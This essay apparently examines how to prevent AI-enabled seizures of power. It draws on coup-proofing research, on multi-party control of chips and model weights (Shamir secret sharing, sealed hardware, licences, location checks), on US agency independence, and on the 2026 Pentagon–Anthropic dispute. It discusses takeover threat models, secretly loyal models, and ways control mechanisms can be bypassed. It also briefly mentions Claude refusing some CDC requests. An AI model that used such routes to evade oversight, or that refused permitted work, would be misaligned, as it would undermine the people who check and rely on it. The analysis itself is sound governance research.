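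Her main cases are Taiwan, the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos, and South Korea under two military rulers, Park Chung-hee and Chun Doo-hwan. Violence fell in Taiwan during the 1950s, where a single bureau came to coordinate the security services, and rose under Marcos, whose many agencies had no coordinator. The usual explanations would predict similar levels of violence, because all four regimes were anti-communist, allied with the United States and facing growing opposition. She also compares the two rulers within South Korea, where Park feared a coup and kept competing agencies, while Chun worried more about mass protest and relied on one lead agency.

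Greitens used rulers' diaries, their agencies' papers and American archives to find out what the rulers feared and how the agencies behaved. She also interviewed more than 140 people, including political prisoners and former intelligence officials, according to the Weatherhead East Asian Institute's *WEAI Author Q&A*.

Chile offers another comparison, this time under a single ruler. Augusto Pinochet's regime had five competing security organisations until 1977 and one lead agency afterwards, and its violence was high in the early years and then fell. That fits the theory, but the violence may have fallen simply because the regime had already killed, jailed or exiled its most active opponents and had fewer left to attack.

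Wright notes that Marcos had begun to reshape his services before the 1972 diary entry that is one of Greitens's main pieces of evidence that Marcos feared a coup, so the reorganisation may have caused the fear. Wright also thinks that Greitens interprets similar facts differently in different countries. For example, she treats Park's seven intelligence agencies as a sign of inclusiveness but Marcos's several organisations as a sign of fragmentation. In Sino-NK's *A Roundtable Review of Dictators and their Secret Police* (2017), Kevin Luo and Adam Casey add that revolutionary regimes seem able to prevent coups without dividing their forces.

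Greitens replies that her theory describes a tendency with exceptions, and that most rulers shape their security services in their first three years, before the services are strong enough to resist. She also rejects the comparison of Marcos before and after 1972, because he was an elected president until he declared martial law that year. Her reply partly answers Wright's point about timing but not his complaint about inconsistent coding. The link between fragmentation and violence is plausible and the reasoning behind it is convincing, but it depends on a few cases whose classification is disputed.

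Regimes with a unified secret police were less violent, but their citizens were still not free. East Germany had one Stasi officer or informant for every 67 people, and its citizens were more likely to be spied on than killed. A unified service could stop opposition before anyone protested in public.

### Whom the division protects

De Bruin's results support the claim that dividing the armed forces protects a leader from a coup. People who cite divided armies as a model for AI often confuse this with the claim that division protects the public from the leader. Nothing in the research on counterbalancing supports that second claim, and Greitens's work suggests that division may make the public less safe.

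De Bruin's study could not have supported the second claim, because it covers traditional military coups. It leaves out self-coups, in which a leader already in office seizes powers the law denies him. In a self-coup, the presidential guard is on the side of the person breaking the law.

Iraq's eight security organisations watched one another, which made it hard for any of them to move against Saddam, but each could arrest Iraqis without the others' permission. Mobutu's poorly trained and fragmented forces in the Congo also protected him rather than the public. They never overthrew him, though they fled when rebels marched across the country in 1997.

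Protecting a leader's position can still benefit the public if voters chose the leader and can remove him. A police force that defeats a coup against an elected government defends democracy, at least for the moment. But the leader may then exploit the victory. De Bruin notes that after Turkey's failed coup in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan purged the army and the civil service, arrested opponents and closed news organisations.

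### Dividing military AI

Forethought proposes that armies buy autonomous weapons from several suppliers, which would work somewhat like counterbalancing. The research gives some support to the idea that this would help stop a disloyal supplier or general, but it would do little to restrain a head of state whom all the weapons obeyed. Splitting command among ten generals would also do little to restrain him if he could dismiss all ten.

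Adding a new AI force could be more dangerous than dividing an existing one. Suppose a president set up a drone unit under his own office. Army officers might see it as a replacement for themselves, as Nkrumah's officers saw his guard and militia. If the AI were capable enough, they might well be right, and they would have a reason to stage a coup before the unit was ready. A legislature could reduce this danger by refusing to fund an AI force outside the normal chain of command.

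Sudan and Russia suggest that before a supplier delivers weapons, the government should settle who will control them when the contract ends. Before delivery, the supplier has nothing to threaten anyone with. But if it later operated the weapons with its own staff, or kept the only means of updating their software, it would have some of Prigozhin's bargaining power when the government tried to take them over. The army could also check regularly that it can run the weapons without the supplier's help.

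Division also makes armed forces less effective. *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (Powell, 2014) argues that counterbalancing an army with rival forces weakens it by diverting resources from it, and *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (Pilster and Böhmelt, 2011) argues that measures against coups make armies perform worse in battle. AI weapons from different suppliers might also have trouble working together. A government that expected a war would then have a good reason to put them all under one system, and an ambitious leader could use the same reason as a pretext.

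### Soldiers who refuse

The most serious flaw in the comparison with human armies is that soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and their refusal has ended many regimes. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan reviewed more than 100 civil resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that defections by security forces greatly increased a nonviolent campaign's chance of success, according to Dawson College's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017). In South Korea in 1987, the army's reluctance to attack protesters helped persuade Chun and his chosen successor to announce elections. In Tunisia in 2011, the army abandoned President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali.

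De Bruin (2021), in *Review Essay 60*, describes military disobedience ranging from a single officer rejecting an order to mass desertion. The form it takes affects whether the army holds together. The Belfer Center's *Why Some, Not All, Middle East Militaries Stand by Their Leaders* contrasts Syria, where many lower-ranking soldiers deserted but the army's structure survived, with Yemen, where whole units defected and the state's forces virtually dissolved.

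How a ruler divides his forces affects whether they refuse orders to repress an uprising. Lutscher (2016), in *The More Fragmented the Better*, argues that division meant to prevent coups can have unintended effects on whether soldiers obey such orders when the uprising is peaceful. Dworschak (2020) distinguishes that kind of division from specialisation, in which each force has its own security task. Peace Science Digest reports that in an average country, the likelihood of defection during an uprising is 76 percent with minimal specialisation and 14 percent with moderate specialisation. This may be because specialised forces let a ruler choose whom to send. Risa Brooks notes in Feaver and colleagues' roundtable that during the Arab uprisings of 2011, the police took part in repression everywhere, while the armies' responses varied by country.

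AI weapons would take this specialisation much further. Each soldier decides whether to obey an order and can see what the others do, whereas drones that run the same model will mostly respond in the same way. Whoever trains the model therefore largely decides in advance whether they refuse. A well-trained model might refuse unlawful orders more reliably than soldiers, who can be pressured through threats to their families or pensions. But if the ruler could have the model retrained, he could remove that refusal from the whole force at once. Buying from several suppliers would not help if one obedient supplier's weapons were enough to clear a square or surround a parliament.

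Unlike the members of a presidential guard, drones also have no positions to lose in a coup, so they would defend the government only if their designers had trained them to or the people in command told them to.

AI could also weaken the tradeoff that Greitens describes. Until now, a ruler who wanted to know what the public was planning needed a huge security service with informants throughout society. A country of 50 million people would need about 750,000 officers and informants to match the Stasi's ratio. Such a service is hard to staff from one loyal clan, and its chief may become a rival. If AI could read messages and follow suspects, a small, trusted service might know as much as the Stasi did. The ruler could then keep his human subordinates divided to prevent a coup and still watch the public closely.

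## Making chips and models need several approvals

A ruler who already has the chips and the weights may ignore a court that tries to limit how he uses them. Joint control would be harder to override if it were built into the technology, so that nobody could use them without several parties' approval.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) proposed requiring several parties, such as regulators, independent auditors and an international body, to approve the riskiest training runs. Each party would approve a run by adding a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The chips would start the run only when every party had signed. Sastry and colleagues called the idea speculative and thought that only extreme dangers might justify it.

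They compared it to permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that take more than one authorised person to open. The comparison works better for restraining rogue officers than for restraining heads of government. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear strike, and the locks keep other people from using a weapon without that order. A lock that restrained a president would need key-holders the president could not command or dismiss.

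Sastry and colleagues also saw that a veto stops one party from acting alone but gives every holder great power over technical progress. Holders need to know enough about a training run to judge it, and the developer may consider those details trade secrets. Cryptographers can sometimes prove a claim about a secret without revealing the secret, but Sastry and colleagues wanted more research on whether that would work for training runs.

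A year later, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more detailed design. Each AI chip would be sealed in an enclosure with a second processor that can read the data and instructions passing in and out. This processor could report what the chip had done, or block work that broke a set of rules. Changing the rules or starting a large training run could require signatures from a group of states. The processor could also stop the chip unless its owner installed a newly signed update about every three months. If anyone broke the seal, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

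Petrie and colleagues are confident some version is feasible, but they expect the work to take several years. In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still described these devices as conceptual. The features Nvidia and Congress were discussing in late 2026 are much simpler.

### Splitting a key among several holders

The mathematics for locking up a stored model is much older. Threshold secret sharing splits a secret among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, while fewer than *k* learn nothing about it. *Truth, Justice, and Secrecy* (2025) describes the standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

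To let any two of three holders rebuild the secret, the method uses a straight line, because two points determine a line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

1. Suppose the secret is 7. The person who splits it picks a random slope, say 3, and writes down the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The secret is the height of the line at *x* = 0.
2. Each holder receives one point on the line. A court gets (1, 10), the developer gets (2, 13) and an inspectorate gets (3, 16). The person who split the secret then destroys the original.
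3. If the court and the inspectorate cooperate, they can work out the slope, (16 − 10) / (3 − 1) = 3. Going back one step from the court's point gives 10 − 3 = 7.
4. The developer alone has only the point (2, 13), and a line through it could have almost any height at *x* = 0.

With ordinary whole numbers, the developer would still learn that the secret is odd, because two steps along the line always add an even number and the developer's number is 13. Real systems avoid this by keeping only the remainder after dividing by a prime number, much as a clock starts again after 12. If the prime is 17, the three points above stay the same. But a secret of 8 with a slope of 11 would also give the developer 13, because 8 + 22 = 30, and 30 divided by 17 leaves 13. Each possible secret from 0 to 16 fits exactly one slope, so the developer can't rule any of them out. Real systems use primes so large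 that a guess has almost no chance of being right.

For a higher threshold, the line becomes a curve. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) gives the general form:

*y* = *a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹

The secret is *a*₀, the other coefficients are random, and it takes *k* points to determine the curve. With a threshold of three, for example, the curve is a parabola.

To protect a model, a developer would encrypt the weights with a long random key and split only the key into shares. Forethought's plan for a joint AI project could work this way. It would require at least six of nine founding countries to cooperate to unlock the weights, so any four could keep the model locked. If up to three countries lost their shares, the others could still unlock it together.

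The method does not protect unencrypted copies made earlier. Whoever creates and splits the key also sees all of it, unless the holders use a more elaborate method to create the key together.

### After the holders unlock the model

A computer needs the decrypted weights to run the model. Once the holders have rebuilt the key on an ordinary server, the server's operator can copy the weights and run the model without the holders' approval. For example, if a court and a developer unlocked a model for a month to defend a power grid, the operator could keep a copy and use it to attack a grid after the month ended.

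One remedy is to let only sealed hardware decrypt the weights. Chipmakers already sell a partial version, called confidential computing, which encrypts data while a chip works on it. According to Petrie and colleagues, in April 2025 it did not yet work across several AI chips, which frontier models require, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

Another remedy is to keep the weights divided permanently. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes "shared model governance", in which nobody can train or run a model unless all the parties agree. Each party might hold a different part of the model, or they might all compute on numbers that are encrypted or split among them, without revealing the underlying values.

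Computing on divided numbers is possible but slow. In the line example, if the holders have shares of two secrets, each can add its own two shares, and the results lie on a new line whose height at *x* = 0 is the sum of the secrets. If they multiply their shares instead, the results lie on a parabola, so two holders are no longer enough to recover the answer. The holders must exchange messages to turn the parabola back into a line before they continue. A large model performs vast numbers of multiplications, so these exchanges take a lot of time.

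Researchers have done this on a small scale. In *PraxiMLP* (2025), three parties jointly compute a small neural network, and any two of them together hold all the pieces of each secret. Its security model assumes that all three follow the agreed procedure and at most try to learn more than they should, but someone attempting a coup probably wouldn't follow the procedure. *NOMAI* (2026) uses Shamir's method in training a model whose weights stay private.

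Even if these methods worked for frontier models, the key-holders would not control how people used the results of the computations they approved. Petrie and colleagues note that a chip used to search software for flaws cannot detect whether its user plans to repair or exploit them.

### Cloud providers, licences, reviewers and logs

A split key is only one place to require approval. Four others differ mainly in who ends up with the power.

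| Point of control | Who holds the power | What it can prevent | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers that verify customers | The provider and the government that sets its rules | Secretly renting large amounts of compute | In use, with new US rules |
| Chips that need a renewable licence | Whoever signs the licences | Running for long without fresh approval | Designs only; companies do use location checks |
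| Several reviewers for changes to a model | The developer's management | One employee altering the model alone | Company practice, with little outside proof |
| Logs that outsiders hold | The outsiders | Hiding or rewriting what happened | Research |

Cloud companies profit from accepting customers, so Sastry and colleagues would have regulators set the conditions for renting compute. For example, a developer planning a very large deployment might have to submit audit results before it could rent the machines. The rules the United States has adopted concern customers' nationality instead. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to provide "significant" compute to companies based in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

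*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) puts the limit for overseas data centres at 12 million points of processing performance. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which score about 15,800 points each on the scale that US export rules use. Nvidia has also begun asking companies that buy its chips and rent them out ("neoclouds") for customer lists before it allocates any chips to them.

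None of this is joint control. According to BIS (2026), executive bodies including the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule. BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, filed it on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The executive branch can therefore change who may rent powerful chips, even far outside the United States, in less than a week. Congress may soon get a small share of this authority. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders have agreed to add a measure to the annual defence bill that would give Congress 30 days to block some licences for sales of advanced chips.

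Renewable licences could also limit what a chip does after its sale. In Sastry and colleagues' version, a regulator periodically renews a signed certificate on the chip, and the chip stops or slows down if the certificate expires. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), each licence also covers only a fixed amount of computation. The chip can check the licence and count its own computations without a network connection, so the approving bodies need to meet only occasionally, even if the model runs all day.

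Licences could make up for the main weakness of a split key, because the holders would have to approve again whenever a licence ran out. But according to *Resourced Authority*, whoever controls the key that signs the licences has the authority to govern. The chips enforce one official's decisions if that official has the key, and joint control if signing requires the cooperation of any three of five independent bodies.

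The closest existing product checks where chips are. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require neoclouds outside the United States to use software that verifies the location and identity of their chips. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of what a leading developer such as Anthropic uses. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) adds that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, and that the software can locate chips to within about 20 miles at best.

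One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than about 150 kilometres away. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers of this method have demonstrated it on H100 chips.

The Chip Security Act, another of the bills attached to the defence bill, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. It was not yet law in early December. Nvidia's trade association called the measures "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who supports the bill says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Even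 perfect location tracking would not show what a chip was computing.

Companies usually protect model weights by limiting who can access them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving access only to people who need it, and only for as long as they need it, while a separate team monitors how they use it. This helps prevent theft, but it also gives the few people with access more power, so a company would still need the reviews by several people that Forethought recommends.

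Outsiders have little basis for judging whether companies do this well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer that promised strict controls on access to its training code and weights once its models showed certain dangerous abilities. The developer scored zero for measurable security thresholds because it had set none.

Logs can make misuse hard to hide, though they cannot stop it. Sastry and colleagues suggest that chips could record their work in a form that protects trade secrets and that a regulator could check later. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes similar hardware that would measure how large a job was or how long it ran. If a court or foreign regulator kept a copy of the log, an executive could not quietly delete the record of a training run that gave the company's model a secret loyalty.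 Petrie and colleagues, however, listed accurate logging as a problem that needed research.

### Who controls the hardware

Whoever can change a chip's built-in software can remove the rule requiring five parties to sign. Petrie and colleagues would therefore require the group of states to sign every update that changes the rules. They would also publish the design, monitor the factories, and take some chips apart to check that they match it. Without these checks, Nvidia, its manufacturer TSMC, or a government able to direct them could have more power than all the key-holders.

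Physical possession of the chips also matters. Early versions of the sealed devices might rely on ordinary locks, tamper-evident seals and cameras. These reveal a break-in, but that helps only if somebody can respond, and it would not deter a ruler whose troops already held the building. Automatically erasing the keys would be a better defence, because the ruler would then have the chips but not the model, unless he had another copy of the weights.

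A country that can make its own chips can leave an agreement by making unrestricted ones. In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, countries would stay only if leaving gave them no more than a 75 percent chance of winning the race that follows. They must also believe there is at least a 10 percent chance that an uncoordinated race ends in catastrophe, and must not value victory much more than 1.5 times as highly as the existing balance of power.

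If keeping the agreement is worth 1, victory is worth 1.5, and defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, these figures make leaving worth roughly 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.01, so the country is almost indifferent. If other countries discovered the breach sooner and cut its chance of winning from 75 to 60 percent, leaving would be worth only 0.81. The result depends on what governments believe about catastrophe, and a leader who wanted to rule the world might value victory at far more than 1.5.

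### Training outside large data centres

All these controls are easiest to apply when training needs a few enormous data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two ways this may change. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant data centres, as some leading developers already do. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their machines over the internet, and there might eventually be no central organisation in charge.

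Both depend on new methods that let groups of chips exchange data much less often, in some cases about 500 times less. Start-ups have used these methods to train models of around 10 billion parameters using machines on different continents. The machines training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, combined their results only once every 38 minutes. The models performed worse than others of similar size, though their makers mostly wanted to show that the approach was possible.

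Distributed training weakens oversight if each cloud provider sees only part of a large training run, so providers would have to share information. Kryś and colleagues thought in 2025 that customer checks and monitoring were developing too slowly to deal with this. Decentralised training raises a harder problem for regulators, because no single owner could turn the system off. But it could also reduce the concentration of power, because people could build and own models together and a dictator could not easily shut the network down.

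Better algorithms are a further difficulty because they reduce the compute that a given capability requires. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that language models' efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, with a range of 5.3 to 13 months. At the central rate, matching a current model's capability in three years would take about a twentieth of the compute it takes today. Across the range, the fraction runs from about a seventh to less than a hundredth. A rule that applied only above a fixed amount of compute would therefore miss increasingly capable models.

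These trends weaken controls against terrorists more than those against a would-be ruler. A terrorist might need only one dangerous model and a few machines to run it, but someone replacing soldiers and officials with AI would need to run a great many copies. Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest owners of chips to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt the same new methods. Joint control of the biggest data centres could therefore still help prevent a coup even if it no longer kept dangerous capabilities from spreading.

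### A switch that a government could seize

Any mechanism that can stop chips gives power to whoever controls it. Sastry and colleagues warn that attackers or misaligned AI could use such a mechanism to disable important computer systems remotely, and that control through compute could help entrench authoritarian regimes.

Much milder measures have met similar objections. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that the Chip Security Act's location checks would create new security weaknesses. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that compulsory tracking would make American AI technology look government-controlled. Nvidia has said its chips should have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

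In an explainer entitled *The Chip Security Act*, supporters of the bill reply that it forbids such features. But the text they quote only bars interpreting the bill as requiring a kill switch. That would not by itself prevent a later rule from requiring one.

Petrie and colleagues accept that their proposal has significant potential for abuse, but argue that if several major states had to approve every rule, none could easily use the rules for its own political ends. They add that devices that only verified what chips had done would give governments no new power to coerce anyone. They also argue that governments will impose some kind of oversight anyway if AI proves as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that this hardware could make that oversight more private and less one-sided.

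The first reply is strong where the states are rivals, but weaker where the danger is a ruler at home. Petrie and colleagues want the rules to cover only matters of international security, so a president could use AI against his own parliament without breaking them. The second reply understates the value of information, because a government that knew where every large group of chips was and who used it would know which ones to seize first.

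A licence that expires restrains a president if his own machines need it to run. But if his appointees signed the licences for everyone else's machines, he could shut down the AI of a court or a rival company by letting its licence lapse. Strict licences therefore make most sense for the largest government and company systems, with the signing key divided among people he cannot dismiss. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing.

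The same hardware could guarantee access instead of restricting it. Petrie and colleagues describe a leading developer's model running on sealed devices held by another state. That state could not copy or alter the model, and the developer could not take it back. A legislature with such a device could keep using a frontier model after a president took over the company that made it, as long as the device did not need updates that the president controlled.

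## Whether the bodies are independent of the government

A body's ability to restrain a government depends on who appoints its leaders, who can dismiss them, who funds it, and what it can stop on its own. If five agencies each held part of the key to a frontier model, a president who could dismiss all five agency heads would in effect control the whole key. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court gave presidents much of that power over agencies that Congress had tried to make independent of them.

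### The president's power to dismiss regulators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer law. The president appoints its five commissioners with the Senate's consent. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) explains. By law, a president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Donald Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He wrote that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*.

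Slaughter sued, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in Trump v. Slaughter that the limit on dismissals was unconstitutional, overruling a 1935 precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to him, and he must be free to dismiss them. In the majority's view, executive power includes writing binding rules for companies, judging cases inside an agency and suing in the government's name. A federal regulator of AI developers would need to do most of these things.

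The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service expects that the president can now dismiss the members of dozens of other commissions at will. The Federal Reserve's governors are the one clear exception. On the same day, the court upheld their protection from such dismissal, citing the central bank's distinct history. The court did not decide whether a president can directly dismiss lower officials whom agency heads appoint.

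The majority's view resembles the case for one accountable authority. Officials answer to a president, and voters can hold the president responsible for all of them. But that view greatly weakens divided oversight as a check on the president. Presidents could always dismiss the commerce secretary, whose department licenses chip exports, and now they can dismiss the FTC's commissioners too. The two agencies can still catch each other's mistakes, but a president who wanted them to ignore an abuse could replace the leaders of both. This same shared weakness made extra approvals almost worthless in the earlier calculation.

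Congress can still make a commission harder to control. The Congressional Research Service lists options including taking back some of the commission's powers, requiring a minimum number of members to be present, and requiring more than a bare majority for any action.

The wording of such a rule would matter. Suppose a five-member commission needed four votes to act. The president's party could hold at most three seats, so at least one member from outside it would have to agree. But if the law required four-fifths of the members in office, the president could dismiss the two members from outside his party and leave the other three to decide alone. Even a fixed four-vote requirement could only block action, so it could prevent a president from turning the agency against his critics but could not make the agency investigate his friends.

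### How the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit how the US government used its AI. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute because it sets out the facts that neither side contested.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the terms of use allowed the military to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through its contract. It could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do, or alter or shut down a model the Pentagon was already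 running.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

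Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them and who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a legal category for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

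Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. A few days later he formalized the label under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

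| Measure | Whom it affected | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products | All federal agencies | Lin blocked it on 27 August |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | All companies that do business with the military | Lin blocked it on 27 August |
| Label under a defence procurement law | Suppliers to the Pentagon's national security systems | Lin struck it down on 27 August |
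| Label under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Suppliers in procurements that the Pentagon covered by its order | An appeals court upheld it on 25 September |

Federal agencies obeyed quickly. Within hours, the agency that runs federal personnel policy had blocked Claude. The State Department told staff in a message to cancel everything with Anthropic "per POTUS" (the president). The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) soon told staff to remove it. Congress had created both commissions to have some independence from the president, and the Supreme Court had not yet decided Slaughter's case.

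This is modest evidence that formal independence does little when nobody inside an agency wants to resist. The commissions' independence was not meant to protect their choice of office software, and Lin found no proof that the SEC had made a final decision. The documents also do not show that fear of dismissal influenced anyone. Still, having many agencies as customers did not protect Anthropic, which lost one after another because a single person had told them all to leave.

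### What the courts could stop

Lin suspended the main measures in March, within weeks of Trump's order, and ruled against them in August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found it hard to believe that the Pentagon feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the formal decision, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

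The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed about the second law. It held, by two votes to one, that Hegseth had acted reasonably and had not retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation.

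Katsas's concern may be compatible with Lin's finding that Anthropic could not shut down a model in use. A developer with no access to a model may already have trained it to refuse some tasks. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The Pentagon could test for such refusals before using a model, as it already did with new versions of Claude, but tests might miss some.

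Trump appointed both judges in the majority, Katsas and Neomi Rao, and Joe Biden appointed Lin, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. A Republican president also appointed the dissenter, Karen Henderson. Appointments may therefore have influenced the results without fully determining them. Presidents can dismiss the heads of federal agencies but not any of these four judges. Lin could also act without asking Congress, another agency or a rival company to join her.

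Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court, which had not yet decided, would probably rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. After Lin's August ruling, Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, wrote that the government was expected to appeal as well.

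Going to court also helped less visibly, by getting the government to describe a narrower ban. Hegseth had announced a ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. In court, government lawyers said that military contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A company too frightened to sue might have remained subject to the broader ban.

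But no court could make the Pentagon keep Anthropic as a supplier. Lin herself wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose any AI vendor. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work away from the company by 10 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that it expected to finish by October. Although the courts could limit how the government punished Anthropic for refusing, they could not preserve the company's limits on how the military used AI.

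### How rivals made Anthropic replaceable

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that some reports count seven companies instead of eight because the Pentagon added Oracle hours later. All eight agreed to "lawful operational use" on classified networks.

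Before the dispute, Anthropic was the only one of the Pentagon's original partners on its general AI platform whose models were also part of classified work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. Michael said in May that relying on any one partner was irresponsible, and that the Pentagon had learned that this partner "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted". He and Hegseth both presented having other vendors as a way to deal with a company that set conditions.

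Having more suppliers can make each refusal less effective, because a government that wants help with something it should not do needs only one supplier to agree. Three of the eight companies, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, run leading laboratories. If each of the three independently had a 90 percent chance of refusing, the government would get help about 27 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if it had a single supplier. The 90 percent figure is invented, and the comparison ignores that the government might force a sole supplier to comply, as Hegseth threatened to do.

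OpenAI maintains that it kept the limits Anthropic had defended. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract itself permits "all lawful purposes" but prohibits the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy and so might be able to loosen that limit, but OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force at the time, so later changes would not apply.

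Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* calls OpenAI's claims about surveillance misleading at best. On 2 March OpenAI published additional contract language that ruled out deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data the government had bought. OpenAI also kept more technical control than Anthropic had. Its models run only in the cloud, it operates the safety software, and its own security-cleared staff are involved, so it might notice a violation that Anthropic could not have seen.

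If OpenAI found a violation, its remedy would be to end the contract. The Pentagon could then turn to the other companies, as it did when Anthropic refused. Forethought considered contracts with mutual vetoes a promising way to divide control between companies and governments. The Pentagon dispute suggests that a company's veto works only while the government cannot easily find another supplier or every supplier insists on the same terms.

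### How rivals helped Anthropic survive

The same events also support a more favourable view of having several suppliers. A government with only one supplier would depend on that company being reliable and honest, which includes having no secret loyalty. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser quoted by DefenseScoop, calls the wider choice of models necessary and long overdue. It keeps the military from being locked in to one vendor and lets users compare the models' mistakes.

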